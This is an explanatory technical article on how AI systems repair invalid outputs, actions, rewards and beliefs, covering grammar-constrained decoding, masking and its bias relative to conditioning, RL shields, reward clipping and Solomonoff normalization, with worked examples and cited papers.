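# Repairing Invalid Model Outputs, Actions, Rewards and Beliefs: How Projection onto a Valid Set Works and What It Changes

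## What repair is and how it is done

When an AI system produces something that breaks a rule, repair software replaces it with something that obeys the rule, usually with no person involved. The thing replaced may be a text, an action such as a steering command, a reward (a number measuring how well a learning system did) or a set of probabilities. The next part of the system receives only the replacement. Engineers use repair because that next part is often an ordinary program, and one missing brace can crash it.

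*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A program asks a language model "If 3(2x − 1) = 81, what is x?" and needs the reply as a JSON object, a text format for exchanging data between programs, with one field called "answer". Without that restriction, a model tends to open in prose, with something like "The answer is 14." The software prevents this by removing, at every step, the continuations that could not belong to the required object. So the model writes a brace, a quotation mark and the field name, and then gives 27 as the answer. The result is valid JSON, but 27 is the value of 2x − 1, and the model still had to add 1 and halve the result to get x = 14. When a model wrote a free draft first and the software enforced the format only afterwards, the answer field held 14.

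The object containing 27 passes every format check, but its content is incorrect. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small language models, identifies this kind of valid but wrong output as the outcome to worry about, rather than broken JSON alone.

### The valid set and four ways into it

The valid set contains every item that satisfies the rule. In the algebra example, it includes `{"answer": "14"}`, `{"answer": "27"}` and even `{"answer": "banana"}`, because the rule allows any text in the field. A repair guarantees only that the result belongs to this set. Most repairs use one of four operations.

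Projection replaces an item with the closest member of the valid set, under a stated measure of distance. If a drone's thrust may not exceed length 1 and its controller proposes the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5, projection returns (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and length 1. The choice of measure can change the result. Suppose a forecast gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.5. Under ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest pair that sums to one is 0.6 and 0.4. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, it is about 0.58 and 0.42.

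Masking and renormalizing sets the probability of each forbidden option to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to one. If a model gives 0.90 to various prose openings, 0.08 to a curly brace and 0.02 to a square bracket, and only the last two are allowed, they become 0.8 and 0.2. The software multiplies both by ten, so the brace is still four times as likely as the bracket. The scaling factor is one divided by the feasible mass, which is the total probability the model gave to the allowed options, here 0.10.

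Clipping, a common one-dimensional form of projection, replaces a number that lies beyond a limit with the limit itself. If the permitted range is −1 to 1, rewards of 7 and 2 both become 1, while a reward of 0.4 stays the same. Clipping destroys information, because afterward nobody can tell which reward was 7 and which was 2.

A fallback replaces an invalid output or action without trying to stay close to it. If a car's controller proposes 80 km/h where anything above 50 is unsafe, projection gives 50, while a fallback of emergency braking gives 0. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of ways to keep learning agents safe, identifies two common fallbacks: a safe action drawn at random and a fixed failsafe controller. The failsafe is sometimes the only feasible choice, since working out the full set of safe actions can take longer than the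 situation allows. Commercial chat products also use fallbacks for text. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes how a customer can block a harmful response and replace it with a prepared message.

### Tokens, grammars and schemas

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens chosen at each step.

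A language model's output depends heavily on how a token is picked after the model has scored the options. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with the prompt "Once upon a time,". Taking the most likely token at every step leads to a young girl in a small village, while a looser random draw from the same model leads to rivers that run backwards. Constrained decoding acts between scoring and picking, setting the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity before the softmax so that its probability is exactly zero. This is masking and renormalizing, repeated at each token.

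The software needs a grammar to determine which tokens to forbid. A grammar is a finite set of rules that generates all the legal strings and no others. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) uses a toy grammar in which the symbol S can become either BC or BC followed by another S. This grammar generates BC, BCBC, BCBCBC and so on. Rules that refer to themselves can also describe brackets nested to any depth, which JSON requires.

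Most developers write a schema, a formal description of the fields and values that the output must contain, and a provider converts it into a grammar. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of an object with one required field, "value", which must hold a number. An opening brace is legal as the first token but not after the model has written `{"val`, so the software masks it at that point. The list of legal tokens changes at every step, so the software has to recompute it each time.

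The set that the software enforces can differ from the one the developer intended. One token may cover several grammar symbols or only part of one, which is easy to handle incorrectly, and Park and colleagues found existing tools that masked tokens the grammar allows. The enforced set can also be too large. According to *Structured outputs*, current documentation from the AI company Anthropic, the company's grammars leave out numerical limits, so a field that must be at least 100 becomes a plain integer. The company's programming library moves the limit into the field's description, where the model can read it, and some versions of the library check the finished answer against the limit.

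Even a perfect grammar can't guarantee a correct output. According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), masking guarantees that the decoder emits only what the grammar allows, but it doesn't change which outputs the model considers likely. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the sentence diagrams its method produces as "valid—but not necessarily correct".

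### Agents, rewards and reward models

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial. It finds itself in a state *s* (a car's position and speed, say), takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new state. Its policy, π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. This sum is the agent's objective.

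A shield, or safety filter, stands between the policy and the world. The policy chooses a proposed action, the shield checks it, and what the system carries out is the executed action. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write a simple shield as a function S(*s*, *a*) that equals 1 for safe actions and 0 for unsafe ones. The shielded policy is then

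π(*a*|*s*) · S(*s*, *a*) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. If no action in the state is safe, a default policy takes over. Two of the four operations appear here together, masking with renormalizing and then substitution.

Shields are usually conservative. The ones that Krasowski and colleagues survey never certify an unsafe action, provided that their model covers everything the real system can do, but they may reject safe actions. Shperberg and colleagues point out that an inaccurate shield can discard the best action available.

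The reward need not come from the world. To train language models, developers often use a reward model, which is itself a language model altered to output a single number for a response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual recipe. Judges compare two responses to the same prompt, and training fits the scores so that the probability of response 1 beating response 2 is

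1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Scores of 2 and 1 therefore predict that judges will prefer the first response about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 predict the same, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy that developers fit to comparisons rather than an absolute measure. Clipping also needs care because it depends on the scores' absolute values. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predictions, but a ceiling of 5, which would leave scores of 2 and 1 unchanged, would then turn both into 5s.

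### Repair and its alternatives

Software that catches an invalid item can repair it or respond in other ways. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, documentation for a product that checks the output of language models, illustrates the options with a model that returns "damn you!" and fails a check for toxic language. The software can fix the text, leaving "you!", or ask the model again with the error message in the new prompt. It can also return nothing, raise an error, or pass the text on unchanged and log the failure. Fixing the text is clearly repair. Returning nothing is a fallback and a borderline case of repair.

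Asking again leaves the choice of content to the model, but it takes more time and money, and the next attempt may be no better. Raising an error adds little time or expense and doesn't hide the failure, but a developer has to write code to handle it. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* still recommends errors over fixes and repeated requests as applications grow more complex, because developers can then handle different failures differently.

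Developers can also train the model to comply. OpenAI combined training with masking in August 2024. Training on complicated schemas brought its model to 93% on the company's own test of schema-following, where an older model had scored below 40%, and masking raised the score to 100%. Training alone still left about one reply in fourteen invalid on that test, so a developer whose program breaks on invalid replies will want the guarantee that masking provides. Training changes the model to make valid outputs more likely, while masking leaves the model unchanged and blocks invalid outputs.

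Some repairs happen after the model has finished writing. *json_repair*, a free Python package on PyPI, closes missing brackets, strips stray prose and, when the developer supplies a schema, converts the text "1" into the number 1. It also has a "salvage" mode, which can fill in a required field that the model left out, sometimes with the first value the schema permits. If the schema lists "positive", "negative" and "neutral" in that order, this mode can record a missing opinion as "positive". The package also has a strict setting, which raises an error instead of repairing the text.

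Network engineers had this argument long before language models. Under the "robustness principle" of internet protocols, programs should be strict in what they send and tolerant in what they accept. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), the Internet Architecture Board's RFC 9413, discusses the hazards of applying this principle too broadly, such as protocol decay. It proposes active maintenance of the protocols instead, including what it calls "virtuous intolerance".

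### Repair at use and repair during training

A developer can add a repair to a finished system or run it while the system learns. In a finished system the policy is fixed, so the repair changes only the output. A system that is still learning adapts to the repair. Suppose the shield changes proposed speeds of 80 and 120 km/h to 50. Both proposals then earn the reward for driving at 50, so the reward doesn't favor the smaller violation. What the agent learns depends partly on whether its records pair the reward with the proposed speed or the executed one. Krasowski and colleagues list both pairings as established practice, along with a penalty for each correction. Clipping rewards raises a similar problem. If rewards of 7 and 2 are both clipped to 1, the learner has no reason to prefer the behavior that earned the 7.

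### Three questions about any repair

Whether repair preserves the intended behavior depends on whether that means what the system would have done without repair or what its designers wanted, which can differ. Repair can even improve the behavior. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that masking generally gives better answers when the prompt, the expected format and the model's preceding reasoning are the same with and without it, because masking removes invalid answers and moves their probability to valid ones. In the algebra example, however, repair made the result worse.

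Repair can change the objective, mostly when it is done during training. An agent may end up maximizing a clipped reward when its designers wanted it to maximize the original one, or it may rely on a shield to correct its actions when they wanted an agent that drives safely unaided.

Repair can hide from an overseer that something went wrong. In an example from Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, the software checks a sentence that includes a person's name and email address. When set to log the failure and continue, it reports that validation failed. When set to fix the sentence, it blanks out the name and email address and reports that validation passed. The software keeps the failure in its history, but a program that reads only the pass/fail result will miss it.

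Visibility matters most when the system should abstain from answering or acting. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested models on a form with a required field for a customer's mood, when nobody had transcribed the customer's call. The form had no option for "unknown". A model that refused in prose broke the format, and the program waiting for the form could not distinguish an honest refusal from an outage. OpenAI and Anthropic address part of this problem by letting safety refusals break the format and marking them with a separate signal.

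The evidence on these questions comes from theorems, controlled experiments and reports from deployed systems. A theorem can establish what a repair must do when the theorem's assumptions hold, but not how often real systems meet them. Controlled experiments vary only the repair, so they can show what it changes, at least for the models and tasks tested. Reports from deployed systems show which failures reach users and what the consequences are, but they seldom isolate a cause. They are also biased, because failures that a repair hides well rarely get reported.

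## Mathematical results on repaired text

Masking is the best-understood way to repair text because a short formula gives the probability of every valid text after the repair. The formula shows which valid texts rise most in probability, and it resolves an apparent disagreement between two 2026 papers about whether enforcing a format makes answers worse.

### Masking as a projection

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution *q* from a distribution *p* is

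KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*x*) log₂(*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over the options to which *q* gives some probability. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters. Here *p* is the model's distribution and *q* is the repaired one. With the two swapped, the divergence would be infinite for any repair that ruled out an option the model might have chosen.

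Now suppose a grammar allows only some of the possible next tokens. Let α be the feasible mass, and let *m* be the distribution that masking and renormalizing produces, so that *p*(*x*) = α · *m*(*x*) for every allowed token. Take any distribution *q* that uses only allowed tokens. Substituting for *p* in the definition gives

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = KL(*q* ‖ *m*) + log₂(1/α).

The last term does not depend on *q*, and the term before it is zero only when *q* equals *m*. So masking and renormalizing the model's distribution projects it onto the allowed tokens and moves it a distance of log₂(1/α).

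In the earlier example of the curly brace and the square bracket, the feasible mass was 0.10, so masking moves the distribution by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Giving each bracket a probability of 0.5 would also obey the rule, but would move the distribution farther, by 3.6 bits. Masking moves the distribution by 1 bit when the feasible mass is one half, and by about 10 bits when it is one in a thousand.

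Over a whole text these distances add up. Reddy and colleagues show that the KL divergence between the masked and unmasked distributions over whole texts is the average, over texts drawn with the mask on, of

log₂(1/α₁) + log₂(1/α₂) + … + log₂(1/αₙ),

with one term for each token. They call this the "projection tax". Multiplying the per-token probabilities together also gives the masked probability of any particular valid text *z*:

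masked(*z*) = *p*(*z*) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ).

Each feasible mass is at most 1, so repair never makes a valid text less likely. But the feasible masses depend on the tokens already written, so the probability of some valid texts rises far more than that of others. Most of the results below follow from this formula.

A large tax does not by itself mean that masking has favored the wrong text. In the algebra example, where the model answered 27 instead of 14, every valid object starts with the same brace, quotation mark and field name. The model gave those tokens little probability, so the tax is high, but forcing them multiplies the probability of every valid object by the same factor and so doesn't favor 27 over 14. The error comes from what the model predicts after that opening, which leaves no room for working. Reddy and colleagues measured a probability of 0.46 for 27 at that point, with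 much of the rest on other wrong numbers such as 6, 28 and 84. With a free draft in the model's context, nearly all the probability moved to 14. Feasible mass therefore measures how much the repair changes the model's distribution, and Reddy and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of correctness. Feasible mass and correctness do tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.71 across sampled drafts on a set of competition mathematics problems.

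### One token at a time, or the whole text at once

Another way to restrict a model to valid texts is to condition on validity, which means removing the invalid texts from its distribution over complete texts and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. If *C* is the total probability that the model gives to valid texts, a valid text *z* with original probability *p*(*z*) ends up with probability *p*(*z*)/*C*. Every valid text's probability grows by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same.

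Conditioning also masks and renormalizes, but once over whole texts instead of once per token. The derivation above therefore applies with *C* in place of α, so conditioning is the projection onto distributions over valid texts, at a distance of log₂(1/*C*) from the model. No method that produces only valid texts can stay closer to the model. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same identity to measure how far a method is from exact conditioning, since any distance beyond log₂(1/*C*) is avoidable.

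They also introduced a small grammar that shows the difference. It accepts only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit binary strings that start with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through the example for a model that picks each digit by a fair coin toss, so all 32 strings are equally likely.

| | 00000 | Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | The 15 invalid strings together |
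|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1/32 | 1/32 | 15/32 |
| Masking each token | 1/2 | 1/32 | 0 |
| Conditioning on validity | 1/17 | 1/17 | 0 |

The mask has no effect at the first digit, because both 0 and 1 can begin a valid string, so half of all outputs start with 0. After that 0, the grammar allows only another 0 at each of the four remaining steps. Every one of those outputs therefore becomes 00000, which gains all the probability of the fifteen invalid strings. The formula also gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. The feasible masses along the string are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, their product is 1/16, and 1/32 divided by 1/16 is 1/2. The mask doesn't affect strings that start with 1, so each keeps its probability of 1/32.

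Masking gives a KL divergence of 2 bits from the original model, because half of the masked outputs add nothing and half add 1 bit at each of four steps. The minimum is log₂(32/17), or about 0.91 bits, which conditioning achieves. Masking is the best choice at each step considered alone, but it doesn't minimize the total. Conditioning changes the first digit's probabilities from 1/2 each to 1/17 for 0 and 16/17 for 1, which adds about 0.68 bits. The four steps that add 1 bit each then occur only one time in seventeen, so they add about 0.24 bits on average.

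Park and colleagues saw the same thing in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, for a binary string ending in 1. About 90% of its unrestricted answers ended in 1, but only 30% did when they enforced the five-digit grammar by masking. The model was about as likely to start with 0 as with 1, and after a 0 the mask blocked the continuations it would have used and allowed only 00000, which ends in the wrong digit.

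### When masking is exact

What masking leaves out is the chance that a token leads to a valid text in the end. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, write this chance as Φ and call it future validity. For a candidate token *y*, Φ(*y*) is the probability that the model, writing freely after *y*, would finish with a valid text. To sample exactly from the conditioned distribution, the software should choose each token with probability proportional to

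*p*(*y*) × Φ(*y*).

Masking uses *p*(*y*) alone for every allowed token, as if Φ were always 1. In the five-digit example, Φ is 1/16 for a first digit of 0 and 1 for a first digit of 1. Multiplying each by the model's probability of 1/2 gives the correct odds of 1 to 16.

Masking therefore agrees with conditioning at a given step exactly when Φ is the same for all the allowed tokens. The size of Φ doesn't matter. Masking is exact even if each allowed token has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a valid text, although the projection tax will then be enormous. Masking goes wrong when the model is much less likely to stay valid after one allowed token than after another.

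How often this happens depends on the grammar and the model. Nie and colleagues measured the gap between masking and conditioning for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and runs from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.17 to 0.68 on JSON formats with between 3 and 24 valid outputs. It reached 0.996 on strings of balanced brackets, so the two procedures produced almost entirely different outputs. The bracket figure is so high partly because the model had only about one chance in ten million of writing a valid string unaided. The JSON figures are more worrying because developers routinely enforce short lists of permitted values.

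The paper also shows that speculative decoding preserves all of the bias a mask introduces. In this widely used method for speeding up language models, a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Engineers call the method lossless because it reproduces the large model's distribution. The term is easy to misread, because with a mask in place the method reproduces the masked distribution instead. The measured outputs matched that distribution to within 0.007 in 33 combinations of grammar and model.

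If a format has few enough valid outputs to list them all, software can compute Φ exactly. Nie and colleagues did so for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid outputs, and the gap disappeared. For context-free grammars in general, computing Φ exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. This holds even for a toy model that picks each token independently of the ones before it. Methods that aim for exact conditioning on a rich grammar therefore have to approximate Φ or avoid computing it.

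### Ways to correct the bias

The simplest way around it is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely, discards invalid texts and keeps the first valid one. The result follows the conditioned distribution exactly. This takes 1/*C* attempts on average, which is about two for the five-digit grammar and ten million for the balanced brackets. A model that already follows the format most of the time has little need for a more complex method.

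Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm called ASAp, which starts out as plain masking and improves with each sample it draws:

1. Set the estimate of Φ to 1 for every opening that the grammar allows.
2. Draw a text, choosing each token in proportion to *p* times the estimate.
3. Go back through that text from the end, and lower the estimate at each point by the probability that the mask removed.
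4. Draw the next text with the new estimates.

Suppose the first draw from the five-digit grammar is 00000. The mask removed half the probability after 0000, so the estimated probability of a valid completion from there falls to 1/2. The estimate also falls to 1/4 after 000, 1/8 after 00, and 1/16 after 0. The next draw then starts with 0 with probability 1/17, which is the correct value. The estimates never fall below the true values, and the paper proves that they converge to them.

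The convergence result gives no rate, and on real grammars convergence can be very slow. The experiments used Mistral-7B, another open model, on 30 small programming problems and six sentences to diagram, with 2,000 samples for each. ASAp came clearly closer than masking to the conditioned distribution on the programming problems. It did slightly worse on the sentences, though six cases are too few to mean much. In some cases its distribution had barely changed after 2,000 samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp can remove an error's probability only after encountering that error, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the text. Unless a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, ASAp is little better than rejection sampling.

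Sequential Monte Carlo extends several partial texts, called particles, in parallel. At each step, the software adds one token to each particle using ordinary masking, then multiplies the particle's weight by the feasible mass at that step. When the weights become too uneven, it draws a new set of particles from the old ones in proportion to weight, which copies promising texts and drops poor ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to language models, and *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) developed it for code and other formal languages.

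The weights undo the bias because masking divides each text's probability by the product of its feasible masses, and the weight multiplies it by the same product. In the five-digit example, about half the particles become 00000, each with weight 1/16, and the rest start with 1 and keep weight 1, so 00000 has about 1/17 of the total weight.

The correction is only approximate with a limited number of particles, and Loula and colleagues note that the number needed for a good approximation can grow exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the masked distribution. The method therefore needs the least computation when the two distributions are already close. With the ten particles used in the paper, it takes several times as much generation as a single masked output. Reweighting raised accuracy from 55.9% to 59.7% on questions that the model had to turn into database queries,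 but made no real difference when the model had to write down a planning goal. The same weighting scheme can also include checks that a token mask can't perform, such as running a half-written program to see whether it crashes, and these brought larger gains.

SHIM, a method by Özgü and colleagues, avoids most of the extra work at generation time by learning Φ in advance. Masking software already records the text's position in the grammar and any keyword the model has partly written. If the model has written "bv" and the grammar has the operators "bvand", "bvor" and "bvlshr", the record shows that only those three remain possible. For each grammar, SHIM draws 1,000 unrestricted texts from the model, replays them through the grammar software, and saves the record at every token and whether the finished text was valid. A small statistical model then learns to predict validity from the record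 and the next token. During generation, the software multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction and renormalizes. Fitting takes at most five minutes per grammar, and the outputs remain valid because the correction only changes the probabilities of tokens that the mask allows.

On 12 of 14 grammars for expressions over four-bit numbers, the version of SHIM that used logistic regression came closer than masking to the conditioned distribution. It took 2.5 seconds per output on average, against 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. The small speed gain over masking probably comes from avoiding dead ends that force the model into long completions. In a test on four database queries, masking beat every version of SHIM on the one query that joined two tables. The comparison puts ASAp at a disadvantage, because the experiment stopped it at 100 samples per grammar and it depends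 on having many. The limit was set because ASAp is slow, and on a full database grammar a single sample took about 84 minutes. A later method from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), which refines its outputs repeatedly, was 2.4 to 20 times slower than SHIM per valid output in a small trial.

SHIM needs some valid texts among its 1,000 samples, because otherwise every training example is labeled "invalid" and there is nothing to learn. If a model writes a valid string once in ten million attempts, the sample will almost certainly contain none. Like rejection sampling, SHIM works best when the model is already fairly good at the format.

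*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the model so that ordinary masking is enough afterwards. During training, the model produces masked outputs and is rewarded for those that are likely under the original model and from which the original model could reconstruct the input. On two of three tasks, the trained model matched or beat sampling methods that did ten times as much generation. Unlike conditioning, this training deliberately changes the model's preferences, so it has a different goal.

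Whether correcting the distribution is worthwhile depends on what the samples are for. A developer who draws many outputs to estimate probabilities, or to get a varied set of test cases for a program, needs the right distribution. One who wants a single good answer benefits only if the model's own distribution favors good answers. Park and colleagues report that on one programming problem, ASAp gave a correct program in 1,588 of 2,000 samples, while masking did so in 12. On another, ASAp was correct 69 times and masking 363, because ASAp was slow to converge and masking's bias happened to favor the likeliest output.

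### Can masking make the right answer less likely?

*Constrained Decoding*, the October 2026 paper that argues in favor of masking, includes a proof that a sound constraint can't lower the chance of sampling the correct answer. "Sound" means that the correct answer is in the valid set. The proof holds the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, and assumes that exactly one answer, *y*\*, counts as correct. By the reweighting formula,

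masked(*y*\*) = *p*(*y*\*) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ) ≥ *p*(*y*\*),

where the feasible masses are those along the path to *y*\*. The inequality is strict if, at any point on that path, the mask removes a token that the model might have chosen.

The result is correct. Similarly, if the software always picks the most likely token and would reach *y*\* without a mask, it still reaches *y*\* with one, because the mask removes only competing tokens. The argument also applies to any set of valid texts, not just a single answer, because masking can't lower the probability of any text in the set.

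The theorem is weaker than it may seem. Suppose the correct answer in the five-digit example is 10101. Masking leaves its probability at 1/32, as the theorem allows, but raises the probability of the wrong answer 00000 from 1/32 to 1/2. The theorem compares masking with no masking, while a developer might prefer to compare masking with conditioning, which would give 10101 a probability of 1/17.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of fixed reasoning, which holds when the model reasons freely and the mask applies only to the final answer. If the mask also applies to the reasoning, it changes which lines of reasoning the model can follow. For example, a format with no room for intermediate steps rules out every solution that needs them. *Constrained Decoding* concludes that a constraint that removes some good lines of reasoning along with some bad ones could raise or lower accuracy.

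Soundness can also fail for ordinary reasons. If a field accepts only whole numbers and the answer is 2.5, masking reduces the chance of a correct answer to zero. Software that wrongly blocks tokens its grammar allows can have the same effect. *Constrained Decoding* discusses a subtler case, in which the model wraps a correct JSON object in the marks that set off code in a chat window. Many graders would accept this answer, but the enforced grammar doesn't allow it. With such a grader, the mask removes correct answers and the guarantee no longer applies.

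The paper avoids this by scoring any answer that the software can't extract as wrong, even if a person would see that it was right. Its disagreement with Reddy and colleagues comes largely from this choice. They kept the prompt the same and turned the mask on and off, and answers got much worse with it on (from 70.8% correct to 47.6% for their largest model). This appears to contradict the theorem largely because they scored the unmasked answers on content, so a correct answer in ordinary prose counted as correct. Under the theorem's scoring rule, that answer would have counted as wrong even without the mask. Their models also had to write out their working inside the JSON object, so the mask covered the reasoning as well.

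Both results can therefore be true of the same model. If a developer's program can read only JSON, prose answers are unusable, and masking can't reduce the share of usable correct answers below what the same prompt would give without it. The developer might still get far more correct answers by letting the model reason in prose and adding the format afterwards. Reddy and colleagues are right that masking can waste knowledge the model has, and their claim is consistent with the theorem.

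Their mathematical argument for the harm is weaker than their experiment. They score each output between 0 and 1, give invalid outputs 0, and use a standard inequality to show that masking can change the average score by at most √(KL/2), with KL in natural units (1 bit is about 0.69 of these). This bound soon becomes useless, because a single brace with a feasible mass of 0.10 adds 2.3 units of KL, which gives a bound of 1.07 on a change that can't exceed 1. Under that scoring rule the average can't fall at all, because only valid outputs can score above 0 and masking doesn't make any of them less likely. An argument that masking does harm therefore has to rely on correct answers outside the valid set, and on comparisons with a different procedure, such as drafting first.

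### The arithmetic of undetected errors

The reweighting formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so the same proof applies when *y*\* is replaced with any valid but wrong answer. Masking can't make that answer less likely, so it never reduces the rate of errors that pass the format check.

Suppose a model with no repair gives a correct and valid output 50% of the time, a valid but wrong one 20% of the time, and something unparseable the remaining 30%. Conditioning on validity divides the first two figures by 0.7. For 1,000 requests:

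| | No repair | Conditioned on validity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 714 |
| Valid but wrong (undetected) | 200 | 286 |
| Unparseable (detected) | 300 | 0 |
| All errors | 500 | 286 |

Total error falls from 50% to 28.6%, but undetected error rises from 20% to 28.6%. Of the 300 requests that would have failed visibly, 214 now get a correct answer and 86 get a wrong one that passes the check, so the failures that might have alerted someone are gone. An output that passes the check is as likely to be correct as before, since 200 of the 700 outputs that passed without repair were wrong, which is also 28.6%.

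Whether repair is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. Suppose a visible failure has a loss of 1 and an undetected error has a loss of *e*. The average loss per request is 0.3 + 0.2*e* without repair and 0.286*e* with it, so repair is worse once *e* exceeds about 3.5. An undetected error may do less harm than a crash in a program that suggests tags for holiday photographs, but it could easily do a thousand times more harm in one that fills in drug doses.

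These figures are for exact conditioning. Token-by-token masking may split the 300 failures differently. The proof guarantees only that neither valid group shrinks, so correct outputs could end up anywhere from 50% to 80% and undetected errors from 20% to 50%. In the five-digit example, one string received all the reassigned probability. If some of the unparseable outputs were refusals, the mask turns those into answers too.

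Asking the model again until it produces something valid gives the same distribution of final outputs as conditioning, but the software can also count the failed attempts and report, for example, that 30% of all attempts were invalid. Masking leaves no failed attempts to count, but the software can still estimate *C*, the probability that the model would have produced a valid text unaided. It multiplies together the feasible masses at each step of a masked output, then averages these products over many outputs. This average is an unbiased estimate of *C*. In the five-digit example, half the outputs have a product of 1/16 and half have a product of 1, so the average is 17/32, which is the share of strings that are valid. For long texts, a few outputs can dominate the average, so a reliable estimate may take many samples. The products take almost no extra computation because, as Loula and colleagues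 point out, masking already produces the feasible masses. But the finished text doesn't contain the products, so an overseer can make this estimate only if the software logs them during generation.

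## Mathematical results on repaired beliefs, and tests on forecasting models

A language model's next-token probabilities sum to one until a mask removes some of them. Other predictors start with probabilities that don't sum to one. The total may be less than one, as in an idealized predictor from the theory of induction, or more than one, as when a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.5. To repair such beliefs, someone has to decide where to add the missing probability or remove the surplus.

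### Why the ideal predictor loses probability

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method for predicting the next bit of any sequence of zeros and ones. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what produces the sequence, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages the predictions of the programs that fit the data so far. If the data come from a computable probability distribution, the predictions converge to the true probabilities. No computer can run the method exactly, but theorists use it as a standard for ideal prediction.

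No program can list all the computable hypotheses whose probabilities sum to one without including others, so we can't admit only those. Suppose a program could make such a list. The weighted average of everything on it would then be computable, and a second program could always output a bit to which the average gives a probability below 0.6. (At least one of the two bits always qualifies.) The average would give the first *n* bits of this sequence a probability below 0.6ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero. But the sequence is computable, so the hypothesis that predicts it with certainty must be on the list with some fixed positive weight *w*, and the average can never give the sequence a probability less than *w*. This is a contradiction, so no such list exists.

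Solomonoff's mixture therefore includes every program, even those that stop producing output. One program might print 0110 and then run forever without printing another bit. As Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out, no algorithm can identify all such programs and filter them out. This one gives its full weight to sequences that start with 0110 and no weight to either continuation. If M(*x*) is the probability that the mixture gives to sequences starting with *x*, then

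M(*x*) ≥ M(*x*0) + M(*x*1).

A function with this property is a semimeasure. For Solomonoff's mixture, the left side is always strictly larger, so the predicted probabilities of the possible next symbols sum to less than one at every step.

Solomonoff normalization repairs this by dividing each prediction by the total:

M_norm(*b* | *x*) = M(*xb*) / (M(*x*0) + M(*x*1)).

If the raw mixture gives probability 0.3 to a zero and 0.1 to a one, the missing 0.6 is the probability of "no further bit". Normalization masks that option, the only forbidden one, and renormalizes the other two to 0.75 and 0.25.

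Solomonoff normalization resembles masking each token, because it removes only the programs that fail to produce the next bit. A more thorough repair, like conditioning on a valid whole text, would remove every program that will ever stop producing output. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of AIXI* that a computer can approximate both the raw and the normalized predictions more and more closely, although it can't determine how close it has come. It can't approximate the predictions from the more thorough repair even in this weak sense.

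### Death, ignorance or a defect

The meaning of the missing probability matters most when an agent uses the predictor to choose actions. The standard theoretical example is Marcus Hutter's agent AIXI, which predicts the results of its actions with an interactive version of Solomonoff's mixture and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the environment produces no further observation, the agent can take no further action. They prove that a reward-maximizing agent with such a model behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, even though the model does not explicitly specify that reward.

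Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating missing probability as ignorance, because they know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a chance of death. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible futures. A cautious agent can judge each action by the worst distribution in the set. For bounded rewards, this worst-case value equals the Choquet integral, a way of computing averages when probabilities aren't additive.

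The missing probability may also be a meaningless defect that arises because some hypotheses stopped making predictions. In that case, the sensible response is to ignore those hypotheses and normalize the rest.

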